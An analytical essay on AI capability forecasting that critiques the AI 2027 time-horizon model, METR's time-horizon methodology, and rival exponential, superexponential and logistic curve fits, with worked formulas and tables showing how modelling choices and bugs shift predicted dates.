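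Lifland replied that the test changes the starting horizon but not the doubling time, which should change with it. He thinks doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so an AI with a far shorter horizon should also have a far longer doubling time. Applied backwards from a doubling time of 4.5 months at a 15-minute horizon, the 10% rule gives a doubling time of about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds, which puts the singularity more than 160 years away. Lifland and Jurkovic now warn in their write-up that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability that growth is already superexponential.

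The link the reply draws between horizon and doubling time makes the curve logical, but the original code had no such link. The reply also shows how much the forecast depends on the doubling time at one moment. The forecasters arrived at 4.5 months by weighing doubling times of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months from different tests and periods.

### The exponential version bends too

The simulation applied the speed-up from AI doing AI research to all three shapes, so even the version labelled "exponential" grew faster than an exponential, as titotal pointed out.

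The code treated the required doublings as a quantity of work, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. On the exponential curve, the ten-year threshold is 73 such months away. Let $P$ be that total and $p$ the amount completed so far. If AI multiplies the speed of software research by $m_0$ at the start and by $m_1$ when the superhuman coder arrives, the code set the multiplier in between at

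$$V(p) = m_0\left(\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)^{p/P}.$$

$V$ started at about 1.1, and Lifland's median for its final value was 8.5. The forecasters assumed that half of all progress came from software and half from growth in computing power, which continued at an unchanged rate. The overall pace is therefore $(V+1)/2$, which is 1.05 at the start, about 2 at the halfway point and 4.75 at the end. When progress is added up day by day, 73 months of it take about 38 calendar months, and the date moves from April 2031 to May 2028.

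To check the multiplier, titotal ran it backwards. It came out at about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. By Jurkovic's own estimate, AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain, which is the multiplier minus 1:

$$V(p) = 1 + (m_0 - 1)\left(\frac{m_1 - 1}{m_0 - 1}\right)^{p/P}.$$

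This version can't fall below 1, however far back it runs. At the halfway point it gives 1.87, compared with 3.06 in the published code. With the correction, the same 73 months of progress take about 48 calendar months instead of 38.

### Should doublings get shorter at all?

If AI sped up research, the curve would bend whatever the nature of the tasks. But the dispute over the 45% was about whether longer horizons become easier to double even if AI contributes nothing to research.

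Lifland and Jurkovic argued that for people, the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. Under the 10% rule, the later step takes about 64% as long as the earlier one. They admitted that this might not hold for AIs, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

titotal doubted that later doublings are easier for people, and doubted it more for language models. They suggested that an amateur can do a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, whereas a year-long job takes someone with years of experience. Language models learn from huge numbers of examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. titotal wanted a measurement of how much easier the later doublings were.

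Lifland has since developed the argument. He told AXRP that short tasks mostly require many separate pieces of knowledge, while long ones depend more on a common set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which an AI uses repeatedly within the same project. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks therefore means learning many different things, but an AI that can already do hundred-year tasks would need to learn little more to do five-hundred-year ones.

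Lifland also tried to put numbers on this intuition. He estimated how hard various jumps would be before looking at what his answers implied for the curve, so that he couldn't steer them towards a date. His answers suggested that the formula bends too much at short horizons compared with long ones, and he guessed that the effect becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months. Making the estimates first was a sensible precaution against bias, but the exercise only tests whether the formula matches his intuitions, which could be wrong about AIs.

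The evidence from short tasks doesn't support the idea, since Nguyen and Fithian found the later of two tenfold steps harder for AIs, not easier. Lifland's claim is mainly about much longer tasks, so it could still be true, but there was almost no data on tasks that long.

Another argument is that if AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite by Kokotajlo's preferred definition, so growth must at some point be faster than exponential. In April 2025 the forecasters mentioned this argument only in a footnote and doubted it, because the horizon might stay finite by METR's definition. titotal considered it the only argument that supported a curve reaching infinity at a finite date.

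Lifland later came to accept it, partly because of a thought experiment about human programmers working a hundred times faster. Suppose that a single attempt at a very long task has a 2% chance of success. The fast programmers could make a hundred attempts in the time allowed for one, and if they could recognise a success, their chance of getting at least one would be about 87%. A superhuman AI might have a much larger advantage, so its success rate could stay above 80% on tasks of any length.

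Even if this is right, we can't tell from it when the bend begins. The horizon could follow an ordinary exponential for decades and leave it only near the end. Lifland thinks such an abrupt change is unlikely. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each AI's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. Lifland expects this fall to become gentler as AIs get better at planning. His prediction is useful because people can check it, but he acknowledged on AXRP that the fall did not seem to be getting gentler yet.

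Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well with a curve that reaches infinity in 2045. Lifland said this problem was unavoidable for now, and he thought it would last until forecasters found a trend whose extension more of them could agree on.

The third argument was that horizons had recently doubled faster, every 3.5 months in 2024–2025 compared with every seven months over 2019–2025. But a faster exponential or a temporary boost from new training methods would look the same over so short a period, and titotal noted that neither would support this particular curve. The forecasters agreed that the evidence was weak. AI Futures Project reported that in December 2025 Kokotajlo was leaning against a superexponential reading. Scores on other tests had also started rising faster, including tests on which nobody expected superexponential growth. He thought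 a more likely cause was that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. He also thought they would soon be unable to keep expanding it at that rate.

The forecasters completely withdrew another argument, which was that the trend would look more superexponential if it accounted for companies releasing their models sooner after training. GPT-4 was reportedly released seven months after training and Grok 3 after only one. As titotal had told them, this counted against their case. If the older models were finished long before their release, more time passed between the older and newer models than the release dates suggest, so progress was slower.

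### From 45% to 90%

Lifland lost that argument but has since become more confident that growth will be superexponential. He told AXRP that in 2025 he had thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he had seen little empirical support and knew that many people disagreed, so he gave the two main shapes equal weight, at 45% each. He later decided that 45% was too low for superexponential growth, and by August 2026 he put it at about 90%.

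The two percentages are for slightly different claims. The newer one is for the claim that each doubling takes a smaller multiple of effective compute than the last. Doublings could still take longer in calendar time if companies slow their spending. The 90% also covers curves that depart from an exponential by widely varying amounts, including some so close to it that the difference hardly affects the date.

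The particular formula has less support than the general idea. In his first reply to titotal, Lifland called the choice of function "fairly arbitrary", though he found titotal's alternative less plausible. Other curves fit the same measurements and reach the thresholds years later. Lifland also said that someone who ruled out superexponential growth but accepted the rest of the model should still put the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%.

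### How far the corrections moved the date

Lifland revised the model in May 2025, mostly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson, and the team later corrected the bug in the research multiplier. Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up gives the approximate effect of each change on Lifland's median in the time-horizon version:

| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Allow for research getting harder as it advances | 13 months later |
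| Correct the research multiplier | 9 months later |
| Let superexponential growth begin at longer horizons | 5 months later |
| Add uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later |
| Add uncertainty about the 10% | 1 month later |
| Raise software's starting share from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |

The effects don't add up exactly, because Lifland estimated them from separate batches of simulations. Together they moved his median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The median wait, measured from publication in April 2025, roughly doubled.

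The largest correction fixed a mistake that Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast. The original model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast for as long as the productivity gain lasted. But researchers use up the easy improvements first, so the same effort gradually achieves less.

The third change in the table altered the shape of the curve. In the revised model, growth was superexponential from the start in only a quarter of the runs. Most of the others began as exponential and switched to superexponential at some longer horizon, so about 90% of all runs were eventually superexponential. The delayed switch made no sense to titotal, because the recent speed-up could no longer support a model in which growth was still exponential in 2025. Lifland answered that the case for easier doublings was much stronger for very long tasks.

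Most of the delay came from the research speed-up, and the disagreement about the shape remained after the corrections. The forecasters regarded revisions of this size as normal in a young field and stressed that 30% was still a substantial probability. That is fair, but a reader who accepted the time-horizon model in April 2025 would have thought a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 more likely than not. Correcting the model reversed that conclusion without any new data on AI.

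The model that replaced it in December 2025 moved the date again. With Lifland's median inputs and a superexponential curve in both models, the old one put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. AI Futures Project attributed about two of those five years to a smaller effect from AI research before coding is fully automated. It attributed about one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, the computing power needed for experiments, and revised estimates of other inputs.

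The shape still mattered in the new model. When Kokotajlo replaced his superexponential curve with an exponential and kept his other inputs, the projected date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the shorter doubling time of recent years, about four months, the projected date was 2030.

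## Can the data tell one curve from another?

Past measurements have so far done little to narrow the choice between these shapes. The table extends Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% horizon for March 2025 along their exponential and superexponential curves, again without any speed-up from AI doing AI research. It also includes a logistic curve with the same start and a ceiling of one working month.

| Date | Logistic | Exponential | Superexponential |
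|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 51 minutes | 51 minutes | 54 minutes |
| November 2026 | 5.3 hours | 5.4 hours | 12 hours |
| November 2027 | 29 hours | 35 hours | 5 working months |
| November 2028 | 95 hours | 220 hours | 9 million working years |

To tell the curves apart in November 2025, a forecaster would have had to distinguish 51 minutes from 54. A year later the superexponential curve is ahead by a factor of 2.2, but the logistic and the exponential are still only 3% apart, even though the logistic will never pass a month.

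### Why a ceiling is hard to see from below

Let $y(t)$ be a logistic curve with ceiling $L$, midpoint $t_0$ and growth rate $k$. The exponential that matches it early on is $E(t) = L e^{k(t-t_0)}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{y}{E} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(t-t_0)}} = 1 - \frac{y}{L}.$$

So the logistic curve falls short of its exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the gap is 10%. The doubling time gives hardly any more warning, since at that point a four-month doubling time has lengthened only to about 4.4 months. When the curve reaches half its ceiling, the exponential is twice as high, and the curve has only one more doubling left.

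A gap of 10% is far smaller than the errors in the data. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A trend line averages over many models, which reduces the noise, but a bend would show up first in the newest few, where the intervals are widest. Mistakes in the analysis can also affect one end of the curve more than the other. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical method that cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, twice the gap a forecaster would be looking for, and those of older models by less.

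The early part of a logistic curve also says almost nothing about where the ceiling is. The matching exponential can be written as

$$E(t) = \left(L e^{-kt_0}\right)e^{kt},$$

and the ceiling and the midpoint appear only in the combination inside the bracket. If you double the ceiling and move the midpoint one doubling time later, the bracket doesn't change. A ceiling a thousand times higher, with a midpoint ten doublings later, fits the early data practically as well.

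Epidemiologists ran into this problem in 2020. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a standard model of infection, with lockdowns added, to Spain's COVID-19 figures. They couldn't tell from a slowdown in new cases during the growth phase when the peak would come, or even whether the lockdown was strict enough to stop the spread. The forecasts were reliable for a short time and then diverged very quickly. This happened even with error-free artificial data, so better record-keeping would not have solved the problem. AI's time horizon is harder to forecast in one respect, because an epidemic can't infect more people than there are, whereas nobody knows whether the time horizon has a ceiling or what it would be.

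### How METR gets a horizon from test results

Each point on METR's graph is itself the result of a statistical fit. The 228 tasks in the Time Horizon 1.1 set fall into 79 families of similar tasks. Usually about four software engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. The AIs then attempt every task, usually several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

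METR next fits a curve for each AI that relates its chance of success, $p$, to the time $t$ that the task takes a person:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

This is also a logistic curve, but it describes how success falls as tasks get longer, so it is not evidence about whether progress levels off over the years. The number $\alpha$ reflects the AI's ability, and $\beta$ determines how sharply its success rate falls. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.6, for example, an AI with a one-hour horizon has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour one.

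At 80% success the left side is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, which makes the 80% horizon shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of $2^{1.39/\beta}$, or about five when $\beta$ is 0.6. The 80% horizon is therefore calculated from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, not measured separately. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) pointed out that an AI that improves at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. METR admitted that the 80% figure had been something of an afterthought. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a detailed reanalysis, states in its title that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. On Lifland and Jurkovic's exponential, a tenfold error in the starting horizon moves the date by 15 months.

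METR draws its straight line only after these steps, none of which uses the models' release dates. Nguyen and Fithian note that the method therefore doesn't build in exponential growth, and they don't dispute that METR found it.

### Rival fits to the same points

In the critique of the *AI 2027* forecast, titotal fitted two formulas, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data points. The formulas fit equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

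*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches the same result more systematically than a comparison of two hand-picked formulas. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from exam marking that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates at the same time. The post combines this with four plausible trends over time, then compares the resulting models by leaving out parts of the data and checking how well each model predicts them. The scores differ by at most about six points, and the predicted success rates are almost equally accurate. The four trends give similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts. The post doesn't dispute METR's account of the past, and it calls METR's approach good modelling that gets the main story right.

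How simple a curve looks depends on the vertical axis. An exponential curve, for example, becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This complicates the usual advice to choose the simplest of several curves that fit the data. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that to say AI is improving exponentially, you need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. Lewis thinks that no measure of AI capability comes close to meeting this requirement.

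This is a good objection to talk of capability "exploding" or "hitting a wall". It is a weaker objection to a forecast of when the horizon will pass one month, because that forecast needs only the trend in horizons to continue. But it applies again when the forecaster has to say what an AI with a one-month horizon could do.

### What the reanalyses moved

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a curve, shared by all the AIs, that can be steep in some places and flat in others. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which is why they found the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks so easy for AIs.

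To check that they weren't just fitting noise, they tested their models on families of tasks they had left out of the fitting. The new models beat the baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy, mostly because of better estimates for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these AIs, the corrected horizon fell outside METR's 95% confidence interval.

A flat stretch can distort the shape of the growth curve. An AI whose ability rose steadily would seem to leap from three-minute tasks to half-hour tasks, because a small gain would get it past the flat stretch, and then to slow down. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability estimates directly, without converting them to human time, and after rescaling, the graph looked almost identical to METR's original. So METR's smooth trend seems to be real, but it may be a trend in ability at these particular tasks more than a trend in human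 time.

The longest tasks in the set take a person about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why human time and difficulty should keep the same relationship beyond that. If difficulty levels off again among month-long tasks, the horizon's growth will appear to speed up sharply when AIs reach them, whereas if difficulty rises steeply there, growth will appear to stall.

The human timings are another source of error. METR treats each as exactly known, although many rest on a handful of attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the timings through to the horizons and the doubling time:

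- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
- The confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider.
- Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It makes sense that the doubling time is much steadier than the horizons. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every point on the logarithmic graph moves by the same distance and the slope doesn't change. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggested that stronger engineers may have worked on the harder tasks, but couldn't test this without more data from METR. If so, their times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical engineer, and the true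 growth would be faster than METR's figure.

All of this assumes METR's selection of tasks. Redwood Research forecasts horizons of years to decades on easily checked software tasks, far above anything on METR's graph. The two don't contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of work. So the time horizon differs by a factor of hundreds depending on the tasks, a much larger difference than any of the statistical corrections make.

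### A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 50% horizons of 15 models that had been state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. They fitted a sigmoid, another name for a logistic curve:

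$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x},$$

where $h$ is the horizon, $d$ the release date and $\gamma$ the ceiling. The inflection point, where a sigmoid stops getting steeper and starts to flatten, fell on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had tried a sigmoid too, and had put its inflection far in the future.

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best horizons in mid-2025 were about two hours, so this fit implies a ceiling of roughly four hours.

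AI passed that ceiling almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, already had a measured horizon of about five hours, according to Cotra. For Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the confidence interval is above four hours. By November 2026 the best models had a horizon of about a working week, roughly ten times the implied ceiling. METR changed its set of tasks along the way, but that can't plausibly explain a difference of this size, so the single sigmoid was wrong.

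The sigmoid had fitted the past extremely well. Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for it and 340 for METR's exponential. Much of the difference comes from how they measured error. They squared the errors in the horizons, so a 10% error on a three-hour horizon adds about twenty times as much to the total as a 100% error on GPT-4's four-minute horizon. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons instead, so a 10% error counts the same for any model. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two scores aren't properly comparable.

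Another of their results shows that the scores are weak evidence about shape. They tried a more complicated model built from exponentials. With the right settings it reduces to a plain exponential, so it should be able to fit at least as well as METR's curve. But its error was more than eight times as large, because they fitted it by a different procedure.

The more interesting part of the paper is a model with two sigmoids:

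$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr).$$

Here $b$ stands for the abilities of the underlying language model and $r$ for the gains from training it to reason step by step, which companies began doing seriously with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The second term applies only to models with that training. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base abilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

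The two parts multiply, so when one technology flattens, a new one can keep the product rising. Ge and colleagues proved a simplified version of this for any number of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection, grows at a gradually falling rate until the last one, and then levels off. On this view, METR's straight line consists of several successive S-curves, and it will continue only as long as people keep inventing new technologies.

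No fit to past horizons can refute this argument, because it depends on whether another breakthrough will arrive. That makes it stronger than the argument for a single sigmoid but also harder to test, since a defender can always attribute further growth to a third technology. The version with two technologies is easier to test. In that version, each part had reached at least half of its maximum by June 2026, so the horizon could rise less than fourfold after that. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach that limit by January 2027.

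Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and didn't claim that a plateau was coming. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile. Their own first curve now shows how fragile such fits are, though not in the direction they had in mind.

### A faster exponential, or a curve that is still bending?

With an early plateau set aside, the remaining question is whether growth is exponential or faster. Estimates of the doubling time have fallen. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's figure of 20 November 2026 is about 3.6 months, or close to 110 days.

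The longer run of shrinking doubling times is still consistent with a single switch to a faster exponential around 2024, because estimates drift towards the new rate as newer models replace older ones in the data. Reasoning training is an obvious possible cause. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures of AI ability and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can use reinforcement learning most easily. The fourth measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

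METR's new figure is consistent with both superexponential and exponential growth. Over the 20 months from March 2025, the superexponential curve in the table at the start of this section completes about 5.6 doublings, an average of one every 3.6 months. An exponential with a doubling time of 3.6 months fits the figure equally well. The exact match with METR's figure is partly luck, because METR averages over its own selection of models. The curves separate after those 20 months, when the next doubling takes 2.5 months on the superexponential and 3.6 months on the exponential.

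The level of the horizon doesn't show which curve is right either. If the 50% horizon is still four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, a working week at 50% success corresponds to roughly 7 to 10 hours at 80%. That is between the table's values of 5.4 hours for the exponential and 12 hours for the superexponential.

Another year of data would easily separate these two curves, because by November 2027 they differ by a factor of about 25, more than the reanalyses could account for. But the superexponential curve would by then be at five working months, and to confirm that, METR would need tasks of about that length and a credible estimate of how long people take to do them.

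### Harder tasks, and tasks that need judgement

METR had begun to run out of tasks well before then. When Cotra wrote in March 2026, the best models were close to completing the whole set, which made it very hard to tell one strong model from another. The set had few very long tasks, and the times humans needed for those were more often guesses.

The November update introduced harder tasks in response. Even so, the title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended. Those long human times are estimates, so the points that most affect the curve's shape are based on the least certain timings.

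Even so, the update is good evidence against a ceiling near the horizons of early 2026. In January Cotra calculated that the exponential trend from 2019 to 2025 would bring the horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's own median forecast was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A working week is about 40 hours, so growth has run well ahead of the 2019 to 2025 trend. The update doesn't show that growth is still accelerating, because the new doubling time is only a tenth shorter than the four months that forecasters were already using at the start of 2026. ErnestScribbler's versions of the analysis differ from each other by about as much.

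Other series have the same limitation. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's internal index of capabilities rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. But two yearly rates aren't enough to distinguish a single jump from continuous acceleration.

The update also included tasks that a computer can't easily mark. In one, the models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the new tasks and said the weak results were no surprise. Work inside companies may be closer to these tasks than to METR's coding problems. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important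 Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons inside companies are far shorter than the benchmark suggests.

The weak results on judgement matter for scenarios because milestones such as the superhuman AI researcher require it, while METR's 3.6-month figure describes progress mostly on tasks with checkable answers. The judgement results come from a single date, so they can't show a growth rate. AI's ability to design a useful evaluation could be doubling every few months from a very low start or hardly improving, and METR would have to repeat the tests on later models to find out.

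## How can a preferred date shape a forecast?

Many curves fit the data, so the forecast date depends heavily on the forecaster's choices, and forecasters rarely make those choices without some date in mind. AI Futures Project's record of its team's forecasts shows that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, so his median was 2027 before the curve that most readers associate with AI 2027 was published.

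It can be reasonable to start from a hunch. Kokotajlo had reasons for 2027 before METR's series existed. Lifland told AXRP that in 2024, AI seemed likely to reach the top score by the end of 2027 on every benchmark Kokotajlo could find. Both men also revised their dates in response to the later modelling. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, mainly because he was convinced by Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. Lifland had moved the other way two months earlier, from 2035 to 2032, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected. Even so, a preferred date can influence a forecast without anyone acting in bad faith.

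### Eight dates from one measurement

The table starts from a single measurement, the 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, and leaves out any speed-up from AI doing AI research. It uses a doubling time of either Lifland and Jurkovic's 4.5 months or the seven months METR found for 2019 to 2025.

| Doubling time | Horizon required (working time) | Superexponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
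| 4.5 months | One month | July 2027 | September 2028 |
| 4.5 months | Ten years | April 2028 | April 2031 |
| 7 months | One month | November 2028 | September 2030 |
| 7 months | Ten years | December 2029 | September 2034 |

Every option in the table has had serious defenders. Someone who expects full automation of coding in 2027 and someone who expects it in the mid-2030s can both use METR's data and arrive at the date they started with. They can do this without cheating, by accepting a result that looks right and rechecking the inputs when it looks wrong.

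Even the choice of start date can affect a forecast. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* calculates the implied doubling time from two start dates. Starting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, it gets about seven months, which matches the long-term trend. Starting from the forecast's publication at the start of April, it gets about four, which matches the faster recent trend. The second figure seems to contain an error, since early April to 7 August is about 4.2 months, not 3.2, and the doubling time should be about 5.3 months. Comparing one release date with another is the more natural choice. On an exponential with a threshold of a ten-year horizon, the difference between 5.3 and seven months moves the forecast date by more than two years.

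One precaution is to write the choices down before calculating anything. Another is to publish the whole table, an approach statisticians call multiverse analysis, so readers can see how much the favoured cell differs from its neighbours.

Lifland took the first precaution by estimating blind how hard various jumps in horizon would be, but his estimates supported a wide range of dates. Comparing jumps at the scale of hours with jumps at the scale of weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. Applied to the whole of the original curve, 7% would put the singularity in July 2030 and 30% would put it in June 2026. Lifland settled on a median of 8%, partly because 30% fitted the past badly and looked too aggressive beside other trends. He knew the results when he made this choice, but it favoured the later date, which is some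 evidence that he wasn't steering towards 2027.

### A graph drawn to reach March 2027

A sidebar in *AI 2027* showed a curve rising through METR's measurements to a superhuman coder in March 2027. In June 2025, titotal found that no version of the forecasting model had produced this curve. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The graph mistakenly placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. It also left out the two earliest models in METR's data, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

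The team told titotal that it had dropped these two models because their horizons were too short to be meaningful. titotal asked why GPT-3's two seconds were meaningless if GPT-3.5's eight seconds were not, and noted that the curve fitted worse with the missing points included. AI Futures Project later gave a better reason: METR had measured the oldest models on a different kind of task, and GPT-3's true 80% horizon was probably close to zero. This may well be right, but readers of the original graph couldn't weigh the reason because they couldn't see that anything was missing. A second version of the graph with all the points would have shown them how much the omission mattered.

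The response also explains where the curve came from. Lifland had meant to draw a simplified version of the model, with a 15% rate to roughly account for AI speeding up research. The team set the curve "to roughly get superhuman coder (SC) at the right time", meaning the time in the story, so the date determined the curve. That is fine for illustrating a story, as long as nobody treats the curve as evidence for the date.

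The graph also had a bug. The code made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. A horizon that grows from 8 seconds to 64 has doubled three times, but its logarithm to base 2 has doubled only once, from 3 to 6. The published curve rose faster during 2025 than the intended one and reached a similar level by early 2027. When the team compared both with simulated runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the intended curve was fairly typical and the published one was at the edge. AI Futures Project apologised and said Lifland had planned to use an actual simulated run before publication but ran out of time.

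The mistake mattered more once people used the graph to judge new evidence. Alexander plotted OpenAI's latest models on it and wrote that they seemed to support one of the team's predictions. Kokotajlo called them consistent with the superexponential prediction, though he added that it was far too early to be sure. AI Futures Project replies that the error made its case look weaker, since a typical run of the model was lower in 2025 and the new models would have landed above it. That is correct, but in the first few months the exponential and superexponential curves gave horizons only minutes apart, so points from that period can't confirm an arrival date two years later. AI Futures Project agrees that the new results were only minor evidence, mostly about how fast horizons were doubling. It has since changed the text beside the graph and published a version that includes real runs of the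 model.

### A curve fit that the simulation didn't use

In their write-up of the RE-Bench forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the best AI scores and found that AI would probably reach 1.5, the level of the best human, between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal searched the code and found nothing that used the RE-Bench data. Instead, the simulation took a range of dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

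titotal at first called this a falsehood, believing that the write-up never mentioned the hand-entered dates. They apologised on learning that a table listed them, but still thought most readers would assume that the fitted curve fed the simulation. AI Futures Project agreed that the text was unclear and added a sentence to say that the dates were only partly based on the fit. It defended the adjustments themselves. Lifland thought the fit too certain, and the first quarter of 2025 had passed without a new record on the test. The missing record is a reason for dates later than the fit's, however, and Jurkovic's were earlier.

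The fit also depended on a judgement about where to set the curve's ceiling. When titotal let a program choose the ceiling, the program put it close to the scores AI had already reached. Lifland and Jurkovic set it at 2.0 and reported that moving it by 0.25 in either direction changed the date by about half a year. titotal pointed out that every ceiling they tried was above the threshold of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach that threshold.

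A ceiling of 1.4 would mean that AI can never match the best person at these tasks, so the forecasters had good reason to reject it. But they based that decision on their view of what AI can do, since the scores alone didn't rule the ceiling out.

A simple test for this problem is to delete the curve and rerun the simulation. Here the dates would not have changed. The fit could still have influenced the dates the forecasters entered, but it wasn't an independent reason to believe the output. AI Futures Project largely accepted that the RE-Bench part had little purpose, blamed a shortage of time, and left it out of the next model.

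Forecasters can also choose a correction after seeing a result. Lifland said that the corrected formula for the research multiplier was the one he had intended, and it also makes the superexponential curve fit past horizons much better. Outsiders can't check what he intended, but AI Futures Project pointed out that the original code stored each multiplier with 1 already subtracted, which would be odd for the published formula. The correction made the date later, so it is hard to see it as a defence of 2027. AI Futures Project also said the improved fit was partly luck, because nobody had checked the fit before publication.

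The team was more careful when it tested the corrected formula against past speed-ups from AI. It collected six people's estimates of those speed-ups before looking at what the formula gave. All six had worked with the project, but nobody could adjust an estimate to match the formula's results.

### Adding up the most likely steps

A writer can also arrive at an early date by estimating the most likely time for each step of the story in turn and adding up the results. The total can be far too short even if every estimate is reasonable.

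Suppose a story has five steps, one after another, and the length of each follows a lognormal distribution. This means that the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve, so a step can't take less than no time but can take very long. Let the median $m$ be 6 months and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, $\sigma$, be 0.8. Then the most likely length of a step is

$$\text{mode} = m\,e^{-\sigma^2} = 6\,e^{-0.64} \approx 3.2 \text{ months},$$

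and the average length is

$$\text{mean} = m\,e^{\sigma^2/2} = 6\,e^{0.32} \approx 8.3 \text{ months}.$$

A writer who gives each of the five steps its most likely length gets a story that lasts about 16 months. The medians of the five steps add up to 30 months and the means to 41. The median of the total time is about 38 months, more than twice the length of the story. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing all five within 16 months is about 1%.

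This is because a step can finish at most six months ahead of its median but can overrun by years. Each step has about a 19% chance of taking more than a year, so the chance that at least one of the five does is about two in three, but a story built from likely steps includes no such delay.

Assuming that the steps are independent may overstate the gap for AI. Lifland told AXRP that he expects the time until coding is automated and the time from there to superintelligence to be strongly correlated, because both depend on how much capability a given amount of computing power and research produces. In the extreme case, the same factor speeds up or slows down all five steps. The median total is then 30 months, and 16 months is the most likely length of the story, but the chance of finishing within 16 months is still only 21%.

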